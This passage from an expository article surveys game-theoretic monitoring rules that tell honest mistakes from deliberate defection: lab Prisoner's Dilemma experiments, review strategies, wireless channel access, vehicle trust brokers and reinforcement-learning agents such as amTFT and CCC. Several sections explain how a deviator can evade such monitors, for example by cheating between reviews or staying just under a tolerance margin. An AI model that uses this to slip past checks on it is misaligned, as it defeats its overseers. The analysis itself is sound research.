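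Their experiment had 384 subjects, who played for money against a series of anonymous partners. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. It told players when it had reversed their own move, but their partners saw only the resulting move. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, so the ratio of benefit to cost was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. Two further treatments at a ratio of 4 used error rates of 1/16 and zero.

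At the lowest ratio, where always defecting is the only equilibrium, subjects cooperated 32% of the time, compared with 49% to 61% at the higher ratios. Errors made subjects more patient. At a ratio of 4, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 42% of cases without errors, 77% at an error rate of 1/16 and 66% at 1/8. The measure of forgiveness followed the same pattern, at 19%, 47% and 32%. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised by the peak at the lower error rate and left it for later research.

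To work out which strategies the subjects used, the researchers estimated the mix of 20 candidate strategies that best fitted each subject's last four games. They then simulated what each strategy would earn against that mix. The table gives expected points per game at the 1/8 error rate, with the estimated share of subjects using each strategy in brackets.

| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
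|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 (29%) | 8.53 (17%) | 11.33 (14%) | 21.04 (23%) |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 (14%) | 8.40 (7%) | 12.33 (11%) | 23.99 (4%) |
| Defect forever after two bad rounds in a row | 2.37 (6%) | 9.03 (18%) | 13.98 (2%) | 27.90 (5%) |
| Defect forever after three bad rounds in a row | 1.79 (6%) | 9.02 (28%) | 14.67 (24%) | 29.23 (11%) |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 (19%) | 8.71 (6%) | 14.64 (9%) | 29.01 (7%) |
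| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 (5%) | 8.69 (0%) | 14.65 (17%) | 29.67 (20%) |
| Two punishments after two defections in a row | 1.86 (0%) | 8.89 (11%) | 14.72 (11%) | 29.62 (12%) |

Among the strategies people used, a lenient one earned the most at every ratio that supports cooperation. At a ratio of 4, the grim trigger earned 19% less than the best strategy. Ordinary tit-for-tat earned only about 2% less, probably because games lasted about eight rounds and many partners were lenient enough to stop the retaliation. The loss would be larger in longer games between two tit-for-tat players. No subject appears to have used Pavlov, which would have earned little.

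Leniency was worthwhile even though a first-round defection was usually deliberate. At a ratio of 4, the estimated shares imply that about two-thirds of first-round defections came from players who meant to defect. But cooperating once more with a defector loses 2 points, while a breakdown with a cooperative partner puts 6 points per round at risk. The amount of evidence to require before punishing therefore depends on how many points each kind of error could lose, as well as how likely it is.

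Mistakes can even make a lenient rule more stable. One such rule is to defect forever after two bad rounds in a row. Without mistakes, a player could defect in the first round without being punished and then cooperate. Mistakes make this risky, because an accident in the second round would trigger permanent defection. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that at a ratio of 4 this rule is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3% and 28%, but not in the game without errors.

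Tit-for-two-tats, by contrast, was not an equilibrium in any treatment. At ratios of 2.5 and 4, a player could have earned slightly more than anyone did by defecting in the first round and playing tit-for-two-tats afterwards, but nobody seems to have done so. The advantage was under 1%, and people may find the strategy unnatural, but a monitor should not rely on the same restraint from software that searches for profitable deviations. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

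### When players cannot see the move

In that experiment, subjects knew what their partner had done and were unsure only whether their partner had intended it. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, hid the partner's move. Subjects always carried out the move they chose, but a random shock changed each subject's payoff, and they had to infer their partner's move from the resulting payoff.

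In the worked example, mutual cooperation gives each player 48, cooperating against a defector gives the cooperator 13, and the shock is equally likely to be anything from −24 to 24. A cooperating player therefore gets between 24 and 72 if the partner cooperates, and between −11 and 37 if the partner defects. A payoff between 24 and 37 is consistent with either move, and occurs 27% of the time whichever one the partner chose. Players also set a benchmark and learned whether the partner's payoff was above or below it. This let them choose their own evidence threshold, since a partner with a high payoff was more likely to have defected.

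Subjects cooperated less with noise. They mostly played tit-for-tat without it, but moved towards always defecting when it was present. Those who still responded to the other player's moves under noise mostly used a grim trigger. This is almost the opposite of the leniency that Fudenberg and colleagues observed.

Evans and Sesmero argue that hidden moves weaken the threat of punishment in two ways. A player may defect in the hope that the other won't notice, and may also defect first for fear of missing the other's defection. Leniency deals with false alarms about intention, which are the only misjudgments possible when moves are visible. Hidden moves also make misses possible, and leniency makes these more frequent. The two experiments also differed in their payoffs, subjects and expected length of play, so the comparison cannot show that visibility alone caused the difference. But it suggests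 that a rule that works with an accurate log of actions may fail when the monitor can observe only outcomes.

### Limited retaliation when the end is known

All the games so far had an uncertain end. If both players know which round is the last, both defect in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Since they will defect in the last round anyway, nothing deters them from defecting in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The firms in Radner's finite-lived cartels avoided this by ignoring small gains, and players can do the same here. If two players use grim triggers over 100 rounds without discounting, the most profitable deviation is to defect only in the last round. This gains 2 points in total, or 0.02 per round, so an agent that ignores average gains that small will cooperate throughout.

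Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026), in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma with asymmetric players*, replace the grim trigger with a milder rule. After a first deviation, both players defect for m rounds and then return to cooperation. After a second deviation, they defect until the end. The length m must meet two conditions:

- The deviator must earn no more over the deviation and punishment than it would have earned by cooperating.
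- The victim must prefer resuming cooperation to defecting as soon as the punishment ends.

Without discounting, a deviation in round t of an N-round game requires

(T − R)/(R − P) ≤ m ≤ N − t − 1 − (T − R)/(R − P).

Retaliation must last long enough to remove the deviator's gain and end early enough to leave the victim enough rounds to make renewed cooperation worthwhile. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the lower limit is one round. If the deviation occurs in round 5 of 20, the upper limit is 13 rounds. Any whole number from 1 to 13 satisfies both conditions, so several lengths of retaliation can be stable. The upper limit falls by one with each round that passes.

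The length of retaliation needed to deter a player depends on how patient that player is. In one of the paper's examples, two players play 20 rounds, earning 10 each from mutual cooperation, 3 each from mutual defection and 15 from defecting alone. One round of retaliation is enough to deter the patient player, whose discount factor is 0.9, but the impatient player, whose discount factor is 0.45, needs at least three. From round 16 onwards, no length of retaliation satisfies both conditions, and any deviation ends cooperation. If several lengths work and the deviation might have been a mistake, the shortest is the natural choice.

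The remaining incentive is to defect in the last round, and its size depends on when the gain is measured. An ex ante ε-equilibrium discounts the gain back to the start of the game, so in the example, the patient player's gain of 5 in round 20 is worth 0.9¹⁹ × 5, or about 0.68. A contemporaneous ε-equilibrium measures the gain when the player makes the decision, so ε must be at least 5. That is half of what the player earns by cooperating in that round, and it does not shrink as the game gets longer.

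The ex ante version suits an agent that commits to a strategy at the start. An agent that reconsiders in every round faces the contemporaneous gain, which is hard to call small. A monitor that uses the ex ante figure should therefore expect defections near a known deadline.

The model of Parilina and colleagues also assumes that players never make mistakes, and its rule for second deviations would work badly if they did. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of moves, the chance of at least two mistakes between them is about 6% in a 20-round game. In a 200-round game it is about 91%, so most pairs would end up defecting permanently by accident.

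## Wireless devices and vehicles that review each other's conduct

A rule that reacts to the last move or two relies on little evidence. Under a review strategy, the monitor collects observations for a fixed number of rounds and tests them once at the end. It then either continues to cooperate or punishes for a fixed number of rounds, after which a new review begins. A 2010 design for wireless networks used a full review strategy, and a 2019 study of road traffic considered the three-strikes rule, which is similar but cruder. Both are early designs that were checked by calculation and simulation, not in working networks.

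### Judging a record instead of an act

Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, considered an authority that finds undeclared income and cannot tell evasion from forgetfulness. An honest taxpayer commits the offence by accident with a known probability a in each round. Rubinstein's rule punishes an offence only if the taxpayer's past rate of offences exceeds a by more than a margin, which after t rounds is

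√(2k × a(1 − a) × ln(ln t) / t),

where k is any number above 1. With a = 10% and k = 1.1, the authority tolerates a record of up to 15.5% after 100 rounds and 10.7% after 10,000.

The margin shrinks just slowly enough that an honest taxpayer's record crosses the line only a finite number of times. This follows from a theorem on how far averages stray from their mean. If the margin stayed at 2 percentage points, a taxpayer could cheat in 1% of rounds and almost never be punished. With no margin, the authority would keep punishing honest taxpayers, however long their records. The result assumes that players care only about their long-run average payoff, so a finite run of cheating or wrongful punishment doesn't matter to them.

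*Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) added separate phases to the idea and extended it to players who discount the future. An employer (the "principal") pays an agent and sees the agent's successes and failures but not its effort. An agent that makes the agreed effort succeeds with probability s per round. The employer pays a fixed wage for R rounds and then checks whether the agent has reached a quota of Rs − B successes, where B is the margin of error. If it has not, both sides spend the next M rounds playing the single-round equilibrium, which is worse for both.

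Pooling helps because of how B grows with R. Chance variation in the number of successes grows in proportion to √R. Radner lets B grow faster than √R but more slowly than R, so as R increases, false alarms become rare and the margin per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose s = 0.8, R = 100 and B = 10. The margin is 10% of the rounds, or 2.5 standard deviations, and a diligent agent fails 0.6% of reviews. If B grows in proportion to R^(3/4), a review of 10,000 rounds has a margin of only 3.2% of the rounds, but that is 7.9 standard deviations, so a diligent agent practically never fails.

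Long reviews also postpone the punishment, so they deter only patient agents. Radner proved that sufficiently patient agents can get as close as they like to the efficient outcome. He also pointed out that an agent that reaches the quota early has no reason to keep trying until the review ends, and neither does one that has fallen too far behind to reach it. He suggested paying a bonus for extra successes and making the penalty longer for larger shortfalls.

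How much pooling evidence helps depends on whether the evidence shows which agent deviated. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, found that pooling makes monitoring more precise but requires larger rewards and punishments. For patient agents, these two effects nearly cancel if the signals can distinguish one agent's deviation from another's. Earlier studies they cite found large gains where signals could not do this, because a group then cannot reward one member at another's expense. Devices that detect only whether a radio channel is busy cannot tell which device deviated.

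### A deviation-proof rule for a shared radio channel

*Near-Optimal Deviation-Proof Medium Access Control Designs in Wireless Networks* (Phan, Park and van der Schaar, 2010) considers N devices that always have a packet to send. A transmission succeeds only if no other device transmits in the same slot. The best protocol that treats all devices alike is for each to transmit with probability 1/N. With five devices that is 0.2, and each gets a packet through in 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 8.2% of slots. A device that transmits more often gets more packets through and leaves the others with fewer, but if all five transmit in every slot, nothing gets through.

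In the earlier shared-channel example the monitor could count a device's transmissions. Here a device sees only the acknowledgements (ACKs) of its own successful packets, so it notices another's overuse as a shortage of ACKs. If one device transmits with probability 0.7, each of the others succeeds in only 3.1% of slots. The rule works in a cycle:

1. For L slots, every device transmits with probability 1/N and counts its ACKs.
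2. A device passes the test if the share of slots with an ACK exceeds the expected share minus a margin B.
3. For the next M slots, a device that passed continues as before, while one that failed transmits in every slot. Then a new review begins.

Devices that pass also wait out the M slots because they do not know the others' results. Without this pause, they could not tell a punisher from a deviator or agree on when the next review starts. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks*, a 2015 survey, lists communication between players as one way to deal with such private signals, but Phan and colleagues wanted a rule that works without communication.

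Let P_f be the probability of a false punishment, meaning that at least one device fails the test although all comply. Let P_m be the probability of a miss, meaning that every honest device passes although one device deviates. A device that always transmits with probability p gains nothing by it if

(p − 1/N) × L ≤ g × M, where g = (1 − P_f)^((N−1)/N) − (1 − 1/N)(1 − P_f) − p × P_m.

The left side is proportional to the gain during the review and the right side to the loss afterwards. With a perfect test, g equals 1/N, the deviator's fair share of the channel, and the punishment must last at least (Np − 1) × L slots. For five devices and p = 0.7, this minimum is 2.5 times the length of the review. Errors in the test usually reduce g, so the punishment must last longer. If g is zero or negative, no punishment is long enough.

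Phan and colleagues calculated that L = 23 and M = 90 are the best parameters for five devices with 8-bit memory and B = 0.04 against a deviator with p = 0.8. The review is so short that a device fails only if it receives no ACK. An honest device receives none in 14% of reviews, and at least one of five honest devices receives none in 53%. The deviator escapes punishment in 2% of cycles. It averages 0.0721 packets per slot over the cycle, compared with 0.0723 for an honest device, so the rule only just deters it.

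Although more than half of all reviews end in a false punishment, the network loses only 12% of its capacity. When only one device punishes, it gets a packet through whenever the other four are silent. This happens in 41% of slots, the same share that five cooperating devices achieve together. When two or more devices punish at once, every slot ends in a collision and no packets get through. This happens in about 15% of cycles and accounts for the entire loss. These figures treat the five tests as independent, although one device's success rules out another's in the same slot. Allowing for this lowers the 15% to about 13%.

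Longer reviews remove most of this waste. With L = 1,000 and B = 0.0256, only about 0.5% of reviews of honest devices lead to a punishment, and M = 2,500 is enough to deter a device with p = 0.7. Phan and colleagues proved that the loss can be made arbitrarily small if B is smaller than the fall in the ACK rate that the deviation causes. For p = 0.7, that fall is 0.051. If B is instead set to 0.06, which exceeds the fall, more data makes the monitor worse at detecting the deviation, because the victims' ACK rates are more likely to be within the tolerated range, and P_m approaches 1.

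### When the deviation is not known in advance

The parameters above suit a deviator with one particular transmission probability, but a real deviator chooses its own. To cover every constant probability, Phan and colleagues ignore deviations that gain less than ε packets per slot. They set B small enough to detect the smallest remaining deviation and M long enough to deter a device that transmits in every slot.

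This protection requires far more data. With five devices and ε = 0.01, the smallest deviation that matters is transmitting with probability 0.224, which lowers the others' ACK rate by only 0.25 percentage points. If B is half of that drop and equals three standard deviations, the review takes more than 400,000 slots instead of 23, and the punishment lasts about four times as long as the review. At the 20 microseconds per slot that the paper quotes for a Wi-Fi standard, the review takes about 9 seconds and the punishment about 35.

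A device that can change its behaviour over time can do better by complying during the review and then transmitting constantly during the next M slots, when nobody is testing. If no other device is punishing, it gets five times its fair share. The guarantee for ACKs does not cover this strategy.

Phan and colleagues use public signals to avoid an unmonitored phase between reviews. They assume that every device learns whether each slot was idle, successful or a collision. The test counts idle slots, which make up 32.8% of the total if all five devices comply and 12.3% if one transmits with probability 0.7. Because all devices reach the same verdict, they can start the next review as soon as one is passed. After a failed review, every device transmits constantly for M slots, so no transmission succeeds.

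Once the channel has been idle often enough to guarantee a pass, a device can still transmit more than agreed for the rest of the review. But a pass requires a minimum number of idle slots, which limits how often the device can transmit over the whole review. A device that always passes therefore gains at most B per slot. If B shrinks as the review lengthens, as in Radner's scheme, the rule is nearly optimal and is an ε-equilibrium against every possible strategy.

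Radner warned that in some partnerships with imperfect monitoring, equilibria can be fully efficient without discounting but remain well short of efficiency with any discounting. Phan and colleagues avoid that problem by ignoring discounting and gains smaller than ε, so their guarantee does not cover a device that pursues every gain. They also assume that ACKs never get lost. A burst of interference would deprive several devices of ACKs together and could make them all punish at once, which is the only outcome that wastes the channel.

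### Three strikes in simulated Cologne traffic

When vehicles share sensor data, a false report can cause a crash. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) proposes a system in which vehicles and roadside units send their observations through a central broker. When reports conflict, the broker groups those that agree and takes the largest group as its reference. It then calculates each agent's degree of conflict, which is the total variation distance between the agent's probabilities and the reference, multiplied by the certainty of each. An agent whose degree of conflict exceeds a threshold θ counts as misbehaving. Certainty grows with the number of measurements, so θ determines both how large and how well supported a disagreement must be to count as misbehaviour.

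In a simulation of traffic across the whole city of Cologne, 10% of agents misbehaved. When 10% of an honest agent's data was wrong and θ was 0.1, the test flagged about 45% of reports from misbehaving agents and 10% of those from honest ones. If 1,000 agents each sent one report, the test would flag about 45 misbehaving agents and 90 honest ones, so a single flag is poor grounds for excluding an agent.

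Müller and colleagues therefore considered a rule that excludes an agent if all three reports in a batch are flagged and otherwise restores its trust before the next batch. They did not simulate this rule and presented the calculation as a rough illustration. If flags are independent, a misbehaving agent collects three in a batch with probability 0.45³ = 9.1%, and an honest agent with probability 0.1³ = 0.1%. Over 15 batches, the chances of exclusion are

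1 − (1 − 0.45³)^15 = 76.1% and 1 − (1 − 0.1³)^15 = 1.49%.

The printed formula for misbehaving agents mistakenly includes the false alarm rate, but the published results are correct. The risk to honest agents still accumulates and reaches 50% after about 690 batches.

Fixed batches are also easy to exploit, since an agent that sends one accurate report per batch can falsify the other two indefinitely. Counting any three flags in a row, even across batches, catches more misbehaving agents but also more honest ones. Pooling the whole record, as Radner does, works much better than either. An honest agent averages 4.5 flags in 45 reports and a misbehaving one about 20, so a cut-off of 12 separates them almost perfectly.

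| Rule for 45 reports | Misbehaving agents excluded | Honest agents excluded, independent errors | Honest agents excluded, errors affect whole batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flags in one batch | 76% | 1.5% | 79% |
| Any three flags in a row | 93% | 3.8% | 79% |
| At least 12 flags in total | over 99% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

The last column shows how much the three-strikes rule depends on independent errors. In this scenario, honest agents still make errors in 10% of reports, but the cause of an error, such as a blocked view, lasts for a whole batch. Three flags then provide no more evidence than one, and an honest agent is more likely to be excluded than the misbehaving agent in the original calculation. Weaker correlation also increases wrongful exclusions. If one flag raises the chance that the next report in the batch is flagged from 10% to 30%, the original rule excludes 13% of honest agents.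 If it raises the chance to 50%, the rule excludes 32%.

If 10% of honest vehicles have a permanently faulty sensor and the rest never make errors, all three rules exclude exactly that 10%. Excluding a faulty vehicle may be reasonable, but repairing it is better. In a separate simulation of an intersection, Müller and colleagues had a faulty roadside unit recalibrate itself against the reference. Over 1,000 runs, its estimates averaged 0.250 m for the measurement bias and 0.765 m for the spread, close to the true values of 0.25 m and 0.75 m.

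Correlated errors between vehicles are even more dangerous. If the same fog or software fault misleads most of the vehicles at a junction, the broker treats their shared error as correct and classifies the accurate vehicles as misbehaving. The system assumes an honest majority at each location, plus a few trusted hidden observers. In the intersection simulation, two vehicles colluded to discredit the roadside unit while only one other vehicle was present. At thresholds between 0.15 and 0.2, the broker classified the attackers correctly about 70% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 6% to 12% of cases.

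### Later work on vehicle networks

Later research has focused on shared test data and on detectors that learn from it. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated vehicle messages with labels for five ways of falsifying a position. It also describes F2MD, a simulation framework in which vehicles detect misbehaviour locally and report it to a central authority. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses VeReMi to test a detector that learns by trial and error from incomplete data. *A Reproducible UAV-Assisted VANET Dataset Generator for Fragmentation Risk Analysis* (2026) reports that other researchers have built a similar dataset from simulated traffic in Ahmedabad, and that one study found that carefully chosen measures of position and movement improve detection.

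Some of the attacks in these datasets closely resemble accidental faults. One VeReMi attack adds a constant offset to the vehicle's true position, as a badly calibrated receiver does. Another delays correct data, as a slow network connection could. At 20 metres per second, a half-second delay puts the vehicle 10 metres from its reported position. Detecting such messages more reliably would not help the authority decide whether to ban the vehicle or have it repaired.

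A detection rate also doesn't measure how much harm an undetected message does. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* notes that F2MD's evaluation covers detection and reporting rather than how vehicles move in response. The paper's own framework records messages, driving decisions and traffic outcomes together. A designer could use such data to choose a threshold based on the collisions and needless braking that each kind of error causes, instead of the number of misclassified messages.

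## Reinforcement-learning agents that decide when to punish

On the shared radio channel, the agreed probability of transmitting is known, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the two moves is defection. In a video game, defection is a pattern of play rather than a single joystick movement, so an agent has to work out what cooperation looks like before it can notice its absence. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers proposed three designs that use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. One estimates how much the partner gains by departing from cooperation, one uses only the agent's own reward, and one tests how the partner is learning. The researchers tried these designs only in small two-player games, but work from 2026 still builds on the same ideas.

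### Learning the protocol

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) tested an agent they called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) in the Coin Game. Two players, each assigned a colour, move around a 5×5 grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. The pair scores most if each player takes only its own colour, but each can raise its own score by taking both.

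Before meeting a partner, the agent trains two policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) through self-play, in which it plays against a copy of itself. The copies learn to take only their own coins when each is rewarded with the sum of both scores, and to grab every coin when each is rewarded with only its own score. The cooperative policy serves as the protocol and the selfish one as the sanction.

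Ordinary training usually doesn't discover conditional cooperation by itself. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained selfish learners on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a memory of the last round, which is enough to play tit-for-tat. The learners cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move in every round, so that no dilemma remained. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore wrote the rule for switching between the two policies by hand. Some memory is still necessary. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a policy without memory can sustain only mutual defection in this game, while a single bit is enough for a grim trigger.

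### Adding up the partner's gains

After each of the partner's moves, amTFT calculates

D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*),

where s is the current situation, a is the partner's action and a* is the action that the cooperative policy recommends. Q is the total reward the partner can expect if both players cooperate from then on. The agent adds D to a running debit. When the debit passes a threshold T, the agent plays the selfish policy for a number of steps, clears the debit and returns to cooperation. It chooses the length of the punishment by simulation, so that the partner loses more than it gained, by a chosen factor.

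The agent estimates D by simulation too. If the partner's action matches the recommendation, D is zero. Otherwise the agent simulates many copies of the game from the current position. Half start with the partner's actual action and half with the recommended one, and D is the difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves. D is about 1 if the partner takes the agent's coin, and about zero if it reaches its own coin by a different but equally short route.

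Without estimation errors, T can be zero. If d is the largest gain from a single departure, the threat works when lasting cooperation is worth at least d/δ more to the partner than lasting defection in every situation. For the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, this means 2/(1 − δ) > 2/δ, or δ > 0.5, the same requirement as for a grim trigger.

When the estimates of D contain errors, T has to be larger, and the right value depends on the length of the game. Suppose a cooperative partner often takes unexpected but harmless routes, so that each estimate of D has a standard deviation of 0.1 around a true value of zero. With T = 5, the debit has a 2% to 3% chance of passing the threshold within 500 steps and nearly a 50% chance within 5,000. A bias is worse, because if every estimate is too high by 0.01, the debit reaches 5 after 500 steps. Lerer and Peysakhovich note this danger for agents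 that use a learned model of Q instead of simulations.

When Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) reused amTFT in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, long simulations made the debit so variable that the agent falsely detected defections. They switched to comparing only the immediate rewards of the two actions, which is less variable but ignores any later gain.

The table shows average points per game in the Coin Game. The grim trigger here treats any action that differs from its own cooperative policy as a deviation.

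| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner uses amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Always defects | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |
| Grim trigger | 109 | 2 | 33 |

An agent earns about twice as much by cooperating with an amTFT partner as by defecting against it. Two amTFT agents earn 63 each instead of 68, and false alarms probably explain most of the gap. A grim-trigger agent earns the same as one that always defects because it mistakes even a cooperator for a defector.

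Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new, selfish learner against a fixed partner. It learned to grab every coin when the partner always cooperated or always defected, but to cooperate when the partner used amTFT. They could not repeat this in their second game, a version of Pong, because training was unstable with the required discounting.

The debit in amTFT counts only what the partner gains, so amTFT deters deviations that benefit the partner but not those that only harm the agent.

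### Watching only one's own reward

To calculate the debit, an agent has to see its partner's actions and know its partner's rewards. The same two researchers, Peysakhovich and Lerer, removed both requirements during play in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), with a design they called consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC). They illustrate it with a game called Fishery, in which two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point and mature fish 3, and fish mature as they swim across, so cooperating means leaving young fish for the other side. Like the firms in the Green–Porter model, each agent has to infer the other's conduct from its own results.

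The agent cooperates while its average reward is above

T = (1 − α)r_CC + αr_CD,

and plays the selfish policy otherwise. Here r_CC is its long-run average reward when both cooperate, r_CD is its average when it cooperates with a defector, and α is a leniency setting between 0 and 1. The punishment has no fixed length and ends when the average recovers. A partner can speed this up by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer compare to apologising with flowers.

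Early in a game, chance has a large effect on the average, so the threshold changes over time. Alongside the real game, the agent simulates one batch of games between two cooperators and another between a cooperator and a defector. It replaces r_CC with a low percentile of its total reward in the cooperative games, and r_CD with its average total in the games against a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer's example for Fishery uses the 10th percentile and α = 0.05. If that percentile is 80 points at some step and the average against a defector is 40, the agent defects when its total is below 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 78.

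By construction, almost 10% of games between cooperators are below this line at any given step, and more than that dip below it at some point. These false alarms do limited damage because defecting against a cooperator raises the agent's own reward, which soon returns above the line.

amTFT lets the partner gain a fixed total of T before it responds, and in a long game accumulated errors can exceed any fixed total. CCC's allowance instead grows in proportion to the length of the game. Like the margin in Radner's reviews, it grows faster than chance variation, so CCC eventually stops raising false alarms against a cooperator. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove this for games in which long-run average rewards do not depend on the starting position.

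But a partner can cheat steadily and escape punishment, as with a fixed percentage margin in Rubinstein's tax example. With α = 0.05, it can defect in just under one round in 20. It can also cooperate for a long time and then defect constantly. After 950 rounds of cooperation, it can defect for about 50 rounds in a row before the average falls to the threshold.

### Bad luck and bad faith

An agent that judges others' conduct only by its own reward needs bad conduct to affect that reward fairly quickly. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this with the same version of Pong, in which a player that scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2. Players cooperate by hitting the ball gently back and forth so that nobody scores. In a risky variant, the player scored against loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is unchanged.

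| Game | Agent | Points when paired with itself | Points against a defector, relative to two defectors | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC did slightly better than amTFT on every measure and needed much less computation. In the risky variant, with games of 1,000 steps, defecting against CCC became profitable. After a defector scores ten times, the CCC agent still has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of having lost nothing. amTFT still deterred defection because it estimates the expected effect of each action without waiting for the result.

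Longer games would help CCC only if the luck is temporary and so averages out. If a lake permanently had fewer fish than the simulations assume, a CCC agent would punish an honest partner indefinitely. When a hidden factor affects both players equally, Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest comparing the players' rewards with each other, but the agent then has to see its partner's reward.

People make similar mistakes. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite an experiment by Cushman and colleagues in which one player chose between two dice to decide how to split some money. One die usually gave an equal split and the other an unequal one. Subjects responded strongly to the result of the throw, even though the choice of die was better evidence of intention.

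### Testing how the partner learns

In both designs, the agents finish learning before they meet. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, considered agents that keep learning while they interact. An honest partner may behave badly at first, so its current behaviour is a poor guide to whether it is complying. Here, the protocol is a learning algorithm that gradually improves a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of both rewards.

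People or organisations choose learning algorithms for their agents before deploying them. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither side could do better by deploying a different algorithm. Clifton and Riché prove that such an equilibrium exists, under technical conditions, when each agent can verify whether the other is following the agreed algorithm. Play runs in blocks. If one agent departs from the agreed algorithm in one block, the other punishes it in the next, and then cooperation resumes.

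Their experiments drop the assumption that agents can verify this. The agent, called learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), sees its partner's actions and compares two explanations of them. Under the cooperative explanation, the partner's policy has changed as the agreed algorithm would have changed it. The alternative is whatever sequence of policies best fits the actions. The agent then tests the cooperative explanation as follows:

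1. It draws 20 pairs of a situation and the partner's action, with replacement, from the last 200.
2. It calculates the log-likelihood of these actions under each explanation and subtracts the alternative's figure from the cooperative one. A negative result favours the alternative.
3. It repeats this 50 times and takes the 95th percentile of the differences.
4. It averages this percentile over the last 20 steps and rejects the cooperative explanation if the average is below zero.

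The alternative is fitted to the partner's actions, so it will usually explain them at least slightly better, even if the partner is honest. The agent therefore punishes only if nearly all the resamples favour the alternative.

As a simplified example, suppose that the cooperative explanation predicts defection in 10% of rounds and the partner actually defects in 60%. Each defection then adds ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 to the difference, and each cooperative move adds ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81. The 95th percentile for 20 draws is about −5, so the agent punishes. If the partner defects in 30% of rounds, the percentile is about +1 and the agent does nothing. The agent starts punishing at a defection rate of roughly 40%.

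The tolerance comes from the size of the resamples, not from a shortage of data. If each resample contained 200 pairs instead of 20, the percentile for the partner that defects 30% of the time would be about −16, so the choice of 20 acts as a hidden tolerance margin. The 95th percentile also does not imply a false alarm rate of 5%, because the agent repeats the test continually on overlapping data. E-processes are designed to solve this problem.

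When the test rejects, L-TFT plays one episode with a policy trained to minimise the partner's reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate, while L-TFT and a naive learner, which only maximises its own reward, ended in mutual defection. In the Coin Game, two L-TFT agents learned to take only their own coins, but two naive learners did not. A naive learner also earned less against L-TFT than against another naive learner, but L-TFT's own payoffs were very low.

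One likely reason is that the punishment comes in a later episode, so a learner that treats each episode separately cannot connect it to its own conduct. The threat is aimed at whoever chooses the partner's algorithm. Once a naive learner is deployed, carrying out the threat harms both sides without changing the learner's behaviour. Other designs influence the learner directly. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) trained agents to account for how their partners learn. These agents steered naive learners into cooperation, but on terms that favoured themselves.

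Clifton and Riché also tried a version in which the monitoring agent does not know its partner's learning rate and has to estimate that too. A partner that has defected from the start and never changes is then consistent with cooperative learning at a rate close to zero, unless the monitoring agent sets a minimum rate.

### Different but equally cooperative behaviour

L-TFT needed considerable tuning, and Clifton and Riché describe two related failures. The test became unstable when the estimated policies were nearly deterministic, because the logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number. The Coin Game also has several equally good routes to a coin. If the partner took one route and the agent's cooperative model predicted another, the test treated the partner as a defector.

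Suppose the cooperative model gives the partner's route a probability of 1% and the fitted alternative gives it 99%. Each such choice contributes −4.6 to the difference. If one recorded move in five involves such a choice, 99% of resamples contain at least one, and L-TFT punishes a partner that has done no harm.

Clifton and Riché rewarded policies for spreading out their probabilities, so that cooperative agents use all the good routes. This works if both sides do it. If only the cooperative model spreads its probabilities, a partner that always takes the same one of two routes still adds about −0.7 to the total each time, and the total stays negative. In effect, the solution adds to the protocol a rule for choosing between equally good routes.

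amTFT avoids this particular error because it measures payoffs, and the partner gains nothing by taking another route. Payoffs do not help when two kinds of cooperation divide the benefits differently. Stastny and colleagues built a version of the Coin Game in which the highest joint score favours one player. An agent that maximises the total and one that also values equality can then both be cooperating by their own standards, yet amTFT classified some of the partner's fair-minded moves as defection and punished them.

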